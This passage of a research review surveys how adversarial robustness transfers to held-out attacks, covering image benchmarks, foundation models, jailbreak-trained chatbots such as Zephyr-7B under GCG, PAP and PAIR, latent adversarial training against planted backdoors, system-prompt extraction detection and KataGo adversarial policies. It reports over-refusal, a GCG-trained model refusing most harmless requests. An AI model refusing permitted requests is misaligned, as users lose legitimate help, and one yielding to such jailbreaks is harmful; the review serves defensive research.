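*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, whereas Kang and colleagues' core score uses one strength per attack. The nine were the three ℓ types, recolouring, two kinds of warping, two JPEG-space attacks and LPIPS-bounded changes.

For each of the resulting 180 attacks P, they compute a competitiveness ratio:

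CR(P) = 100 × (the model's accuracy under P) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained directly on P)

This works like UAR, except that it takes a separate ratio at each attack strength, so strong attacks count as much as weak ones. A model's average score is the mean of these ratios, and its worst-case score is the lowest.

The best average score was 67.8 and the best worst-case score was 3.3. Every model therefore had at least one attack under which it kept almost none of the accuracy that training directly against that attack could provide, and did worse than random guessing. Union accuracy could only be lower, because it lets the attacker choose a different attack for each image, while the worst-case score uses the same attack on every image.

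The noise generator with extra training images had the highest average score. A network trained only on ℓ2 changes, with a million generated images, came second at 65.4 and had higher clean accuracy (91.8% compared with 88.9%). Without the extra images, the noise generator scored 63.5. On average, training on one well-chosen norm with plenty of data scored about as well as training on three.

Perceptual training with the variation penalty had the best worst-case score, followed by plain perceptual training. A ResNet-18 trained without adversarial examples came third. Its training penalized the changes that random noise caused in its internal activity. All three models had clean accuracy of about 72%, the lowest on the leaderboard.

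Warping was the hardest perturbation type to resist. The best score against elastic warping was 38.5, from an ℓ∞-trained network that also used generated images in training. The best score against the other warping attack was 50.4, from a perceptually trained network.

Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks, which gives better evidence about causes. They tracked perceptual training epoch by epoch and found that the average score generally rose while the worst-case score fell. Elastic warping caused the fall, since the worst-case scores for the other attack types rose. Robustness to different perturbation types can therefore peak at different times in one run.

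In the same experiments, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. A million generated images raised the average score but barely changed the worst-case score.

### OODRobustBench

The largest survey, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers 706 models, 187 of them already published and the rest trained for the study. It tested each model against six held-out attacks: a larger perturbation budget in the training norm, a different norm, recolouring, warping and two LPIPS-bounded attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for networks trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

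| Training | Network | Training type | Mean of six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 52.6% | 26.5% |
| PGD with early stopping | WRN-34-20 | 53.5% | 27.8% |
| Hypersphere embedding | WRN-34-20 | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| 20 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 67.3% | 35.2% |
| 50 million generated images | WRN-70-16 | 70.7% | 35.8% |
| Adaptive smoothing | WRN-70-16 and ResNet-152 | 69.5% | 46.7% |

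Between TRADES and the network trained with 50 million generated images, accuracy rose by 18 points on the perturbation type used in training and by nine points on the held-out attacks. Progress on the standard leaderboard has therefore come with gains about half as large on held-out attacks.

But the average combines attacks with very different results. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line between accuracy on the training type and accuracy on each held-out type, and reported R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. For other norms and larger budgets, R² was above 0.7 in every setting. Robustness to recolouring also correlated well with ℓ∞ robustness. For warping and the stronger LPIPS attack, however, R² was close to zero among ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models. Knowing how well one of these models resists ℓ∞ attacks gives almost no information about how well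 it resists warping.

ℓ∞ training may still affect robustness to warping. All the models compared here had adversarial training, so the results show only that the better ones gain little over the worse ones. In the grids, which compared trained models with an ordinary network, even weak training gave some protection.

Li and colleagues also extended their lines to a hypothetical model with perfect accuracy on the perturbation type used in training. Its average accuracy on the held-out attacks would be 52% for ℓ∞ training on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and 35% for ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10. These estimates assume that training methods stay much the same, and they extend well beyond the existing models, which reach at most about 71% on the training type for ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10.

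The low figure for ℓ2 training does not show that ℓ2 is the worse choice, because the ℓ2-trained and ℓ∞-trained networks are tested on different perturbations. According to the OODRobustBench website, networks trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 are tested on ℓ2 perturbations of size 1 and ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255, both of which can be much longer than any used in their training. The ℓ∞-trained networks are tested at an ℓ2 budget of only 0.5.

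Two methods in the table are well above the trend. Hypersphere embedding makes a network's output depend on the directions of its features, not their lengths, and adaptive smoothing blends the outputs of a robust network and an accurate one. Both methods change the scale of the outputs, and therefore the gradients that an attack follows. The four attacks outside the ℓ types all use gradients, so these results need a check with gradient-free attacks before they count as evidence of better transfer.

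Perceptual training with the variation penalty averaged 55.0% accuracy on those four attacks, compared with 19.1% for standard ℓ∞ training, but it was 20 points less accurate on the original ℓ∞ attack. Two of the four attacks have an LPIPS limit, like the attack used in perceptual training, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. A multi-norm method that trains with MSD and is designed to even out the losses across attacks averaged 26.1% on all six attacks, slightly below the 27.9% of standard ℓ∞ training.

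Li and colleagues also tested CARD-Deck and PLAT, two leading methods for making classifiers robust to random distortions. Their accuracy was above 80% on shifted and distorted images without an attack, but 0% against the held-out attacks.

The effect of model size differs across the surveys. Without adversarial training, larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks did better on ImageNet-UA. Among adversarially trained models, Li and colleagues found that larger ones did much better on the perturbation type used in training but gained much less on held-out types, and Dai and colleagues found that larger ResNets were usually worse. One possible explanation is that adversarially trained models use the extra capacity to fit the training attack more closely, whereas ordinary training includes no attack.

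### Foundation models and surveys since 2025

Newer models do not appear to have closed the gap, though most of the recent surveys use easier or narrower tests than the 2023 surveys did. Many of the recent surveys cover vision foundation models, which learn general features from very large image collections and which developers then adapt to particular tasks.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines pretrained networks adapted by adversarial training. It combines 40 pretrained networks, six datasets, two training losses and three ways of updating the weights, for a total of 1,440 configurations. Each was trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 and then tested against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and random distortions.

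Convolutional networks previously trained on large labelled datasets often did best, despite the popularity of transformers. With little computing power for adaptation, networks that had already been adversarially trained clearly did best, but their advantage shrank in larger networks. The study used small training sets and networks of at most about 90 million parameters. It also left out optimised warps and LPIPS-bounded attacks, the perturbation types for which ℓ∞ accuracy is least informative.

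Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks included geometric masks, inserted objects, artistic renderings and the ImageNet-C distortions. They measured the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused a model to misclassify. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%, and two SigLIP models with about 155 times as much training data had rates almost as low.

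Across the models, a tenfold increase in training data was associated with a rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a rate 13.4 points lower. Larger models tended to have more training data, so neither figure isolates the effect of data or model size. The attacks do not adapt to the model, so these results are more comparable to tests with random distortions than to ImageNet-UA.

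Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50s on images with geometric masks. The networks then resisted masks with new shapes but not masks with new colours, so transfer was limited even among geometric masks. Six people who labelled masked images from ten classes were more than 93% accurate at every mask strength.

DINOv2's successor improves further on random distortions. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a mean corruption error of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, the lowest among the models it compares (AlexNet scores 100). It does not report results for optimised attacks, and neither Zimmerli and colleagues nor *A Guide to Robust Generalization* ran optimised snow or warping. The ImageNet-UA scores from 2023 therefore remain the most relevant evidence about foundation models under unforeseen attacks, and the best of them is more than 60 points below human accuracy.

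Foundation models have failed badly when researchers optimised pixel attacks against them. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes attacks that push a model's features as far as possible from those of the clean image. An attacker can build them on the public model, without knowing what task the features will serve, and use them against a system adapted from it. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, did not protect the adapted system, but fine-tuning all the weights made the attacks much less likely to transfer.

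The same weakness affects chatbots that accept images. LLaVA, an open model of this kind, processes images with a vision foundation model called CLIP. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 cut LLaVA's average captioning score from 100.3 to 9.6. With an adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP, the score fell from 87.6 to 55.0. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) found that Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA without an attack but lost less accuracy under PGD. As with image classifiers, better performance on ordinary benchmarks does not always mean greater robustness.

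## Comparable experiments on other AI systems

Researchers have also trained language models and Go programs against some attacks and tested them against others. As with image classifiers, robustness carries over well to similar attacks but poorly to very different ones, though the details and the quality of the tests vary.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training attacks a network's internal activations instead of its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the network into an early part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into an output. The objective is

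min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

Ordinary adversarial training would use f(x + δ) instead of f(x) + δ. PGD finds the change δ in either case, and each update adjusts the weights of the whole network.

Adversarial training can also perturb a model's internal activations, although a real attacker usually can't edit them. The rationale is that internal layers represent concepts more compactly than pixels or words do, so a small change there may trigger a failure that is hard to find by searching over inputs. However, some activations never arise from any real input, so part of the training may guard against failures that cannot happen.

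Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for one epoch with pixel attacks, latent attacks or random changes to the activations. They tested the resulting networks on 18 attacks not used in training, taken from ImageNet-UA, the benchmark by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues. They plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy on these attacks and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. The improvement in this area from latent training was 68% larger than the improvement from pixel training, and every network on the curve had received latent training.

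Most of the pixel-trained checkpoints were less accurate under the held-out attacks than the network was before adversarial training. Kang's grids showed the opposite. The single epoch of fine-tuning may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test this.

The choice of layer may also make the method look more effective than it is. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept one with high robustness and high performance on clean data. If they measured that robustness on the held-out attacks, they used information that a developer facing an unknown attack would not have.

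They had also planted eight backdoors in the network and measured how well further training on clean images removed them. Latent training again had a 68% advantage when the trigger was a pasted patch, but only 1.5% when it was a natural feature of the picture.

The gains on text were much smaller. A classifier that detects descriptions of injuries was tested on misleading passages written by people, a type of attack not used in training. Latent training had a 1.1% advantage over embedding training, which perturbs the vectors that represent words at the model's input. With the chatbot Llama-2-7B, latent training removed backdoors better than embedding training on one dataset and worse on another. Each method made a backdoor harder to remove in some settings. The study did not test jailbreaks.

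### Language models under held-out attacks

*MixAT* (2025) most closely resembles the image grids. It reports how often several versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot, gave harmful answers under seven attacks. GCG adds an optimised string to a request, while PAP and PAIR reword it. The last column shows how many harmless but suspicious-looking requests the model still answered.

| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks | Any of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
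|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG | 0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| PAP | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embedding changes | 12.5% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| PAP with embedding changes | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Each kind of training reduced the success of attacks not used in that training, but an attacker who could try all seven attacks still succeeded on most requests unless training combined two methods. Image classifiers show a similar gap between average accuracy across attacks and union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack.

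Some of the apparent transfer is due to general refusal. The GCG-trained model refused two thirds of the harmless requests, so it would resist many attacks anyway. The PAP-trained model is better evidence of transfer, because it still answered 94% of harmless requests while the success rate of GCG fell by 30 points and that of human-written jailbreaks fell by 42.5 points.

Latent training has also had mixed results here. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours. In *MixAT*'s tests, two models trained this way gave harmful answers to 52.5% and 97.5% of requests under at least one attack.

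*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap with a newer attack, which uses prompts written by a separate generative model. Against Llama3-8B, these prompts succeeded on 98% of requests without a defence, 88% after embedding training, 94% after latent training and 77% after MixAT training that included GCG. GCG succeeded on at most 9% of requests against the three defended models.

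Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods search thoroughly around each training prompt but use too few kinds of prompt. Their method adds training prompts from the same generator as the new attack and lowers that attack's success to 32%. Because the method trains on prompts from that generator, this result is not evidence of transfer. Compared with embedding training alone, the method lowered the success of PAIR from 13% to 8% but raised that of GCG from 4% to 8%, so there is little sign of a general gain on attacks left out of training.

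Text classifiers allow cleaner comparisons because each text has a correct label. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained spam filters of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters to resist adversarial strings generated by the GCG attack and placed at the end of a message. Filters of every size also became robust to BEAST, a weaker attack. When the GCG string appeared 90% of the way through the message, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model resisted the same attack when the string was at the beginning, though that test used a single random seed.

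Two 2026 studies tested how well training on some text edits protects against others. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, used four families of attack to fine-tune a model that chooses between named options. Held-out sentences that promote a wrong option succeeded 3% of the time, down from 33% in a control model trained on the same number of unchanged examples. Held-out character tricks and irrelevant padding still succeeded 20% of the time, down from 25%. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a spam filter trained on inserted characters came within 2.3 points of a fully trained one on similar edits but fell 19.8 points short on look-alike characters.

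Average success rates understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. Khan and P had 34 held-out strings that each promoted a chosen wrong option. After training on all four families, the average string succeeded on 5% of items, but at least one of the 34 succeeded on 58% of items. The items are synthetic, their labels come from language models, and each fine-tune used one seed, so the large gap between the two rates is more reliable than the exact figures.

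A detector can do better on attack families left out of its training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average detection rate of 99.98% for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions when training left out each of four attack families in turn. The four families may share features that are easy to spot, and the detector only has to recognise an attack, whereas a robust classifier must still give the right answer.

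Studies of vision-language models often test whether robustness carries over to new images and classes. For example, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes tests of CLIP, which links images and text, on unseen datasets. Good results on such tests don't show whether robustness also carries over to new attacks.

### Go programs and newly trained opponents

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than people but has a weakness that amateurs can learn to avoid. An opponent can lead KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture it. An adversary trained to use this "cyclic" attack beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games.

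KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that further training raised the adversary's win rate back to 47%.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and used no adversarial training. In the table, search is the number of continuations the defended program simulated per move.

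| Defended program | New adversary | Search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
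| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% of games against it. The defence did make attacks harder, since this adversary won only 4% of games once KataGo searched more. However, the ninth-round adversary, given more training, still won 42% of games when KataGo searched much more deeply, so the 4% is probably due more to that particular opponent than to KataGo's robustness.

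Only the gift attack, which gets KataGo to give away two stones, exposed a new kind of failure. The others were variations on the cyclic attack that people find no harder to handle than the original. Training on a few cyclic attacks therefore didn't protect KataGo even against variations of the same attack. Mądry's adversarial training of image classifiers protected better against new attacks of the same perturbation type, perhaps because PGD could search the whole allowed set during training. Nobody has defined the full set of cyclic attacks in a form that a Go program could search in the same way.

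Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable case for the defender, because the rules limit the attacker's moves and KataGo is already superhuman. They did find that defending against any one attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so faster attack search could allow training on a much wider range of attacks.

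### How closely these tests match the image experiments

Text classifiers such as spam filters are the closest analogy to image classifiers. The correct label stays fixed, the experimenter can count errors, and a new attack can target the finished model, as in the image grids. Tests with a fixed list of strings are weaker because the strings, like random blur or fog, do not adapt to the model, even if somebody wrote them to cause errors.

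Evidence from held-out attacks is weaker for chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that image attacks need a size limit because a large enough change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, changes the correct answer. A harmful answer is harmful whatever prompt produced it, so prompts have no natural limit. Without an equivalent of the image attack's budget, researchers have to judge whether an attack is really held out. For example, PAP and PAIR count as two attacks in the table above, but both reword the request. It is also less certain whether an attack succeeded, since researchers usually use another language model to judge the answer.

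Gradients are also less useful on text, because an attacker must choose whole tokens (words or pieces of words) and can't adjust each one slightly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that automated attacks often fail even on undefended models. The GCG attack succeeded on only 39% of requests against the undefended Llama3-8B, so its failure against a defended version is weak evidence of robustness. Automated search has since improved. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained an attacking model at OpenAI that found more successful attacks than human testers did.

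### Whether transfer should be harder or easier

Transfer may be harder when developers cannot describe the possible attacks. They can then only train on examples, and the model may learn what those examples have in common instead of what makes an output harmful. The spam filters that resisted a string at the end of a message but not at the beginning seem to have done this. The newer attack's 77% to 94% success rate on Llama3-8B also supports this argument, as do the results in Go, where a superhuman system still had variants of a known weakness after nine rounds of training.

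Rando and colleagues report an argument that protection may transfer to new attacks more easily in chatbots than in image classifiers. An image classifier must give the right label for every picture, while a chatbot may be able to resist every jailbreak by learning one rule, never to produce certain content. They doubt that such a rule solves the problem, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. A model can also apply the rule too broadly, as the GCG-trained Zephyr-7B did.

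Some evidence suggests that models learn rules broader than their training examples. When Khan and P trained on only one family (direct commands to choose an option), the success rate of held-out sentences fell by 30 points, as much as after training on all four families. Training on irrelevant padding without instructions still lowered it by about 16 points. The model may have learned to give less weight to any added text, which would help against new sentences but not against altered characters.

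Pretraining could help by giving a model concepts that a small classifier never learns. DINOv2's high score on unforeseen image attacks is consistent with this, although gradient masking may have inflated the score. Large spam filters also resisted slightly changed attacks better than small ones did. All the models in that comparison were pretrained on the same text, so the large models' advantage came from their size and not from more data. However, size made no difference to how well protection against GCG attacks transferred to BEAST attacks.

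Varied training attacks seem to matter more than model size alone. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to fixed collections of attacks, and report that training against an attacker that keeps learning improves robustness in held-out tests. Nine rounds of training against new adversaries were not enough to make a Go system robust, but each adversary started from the previous one, and all of them used cyclic attacks.
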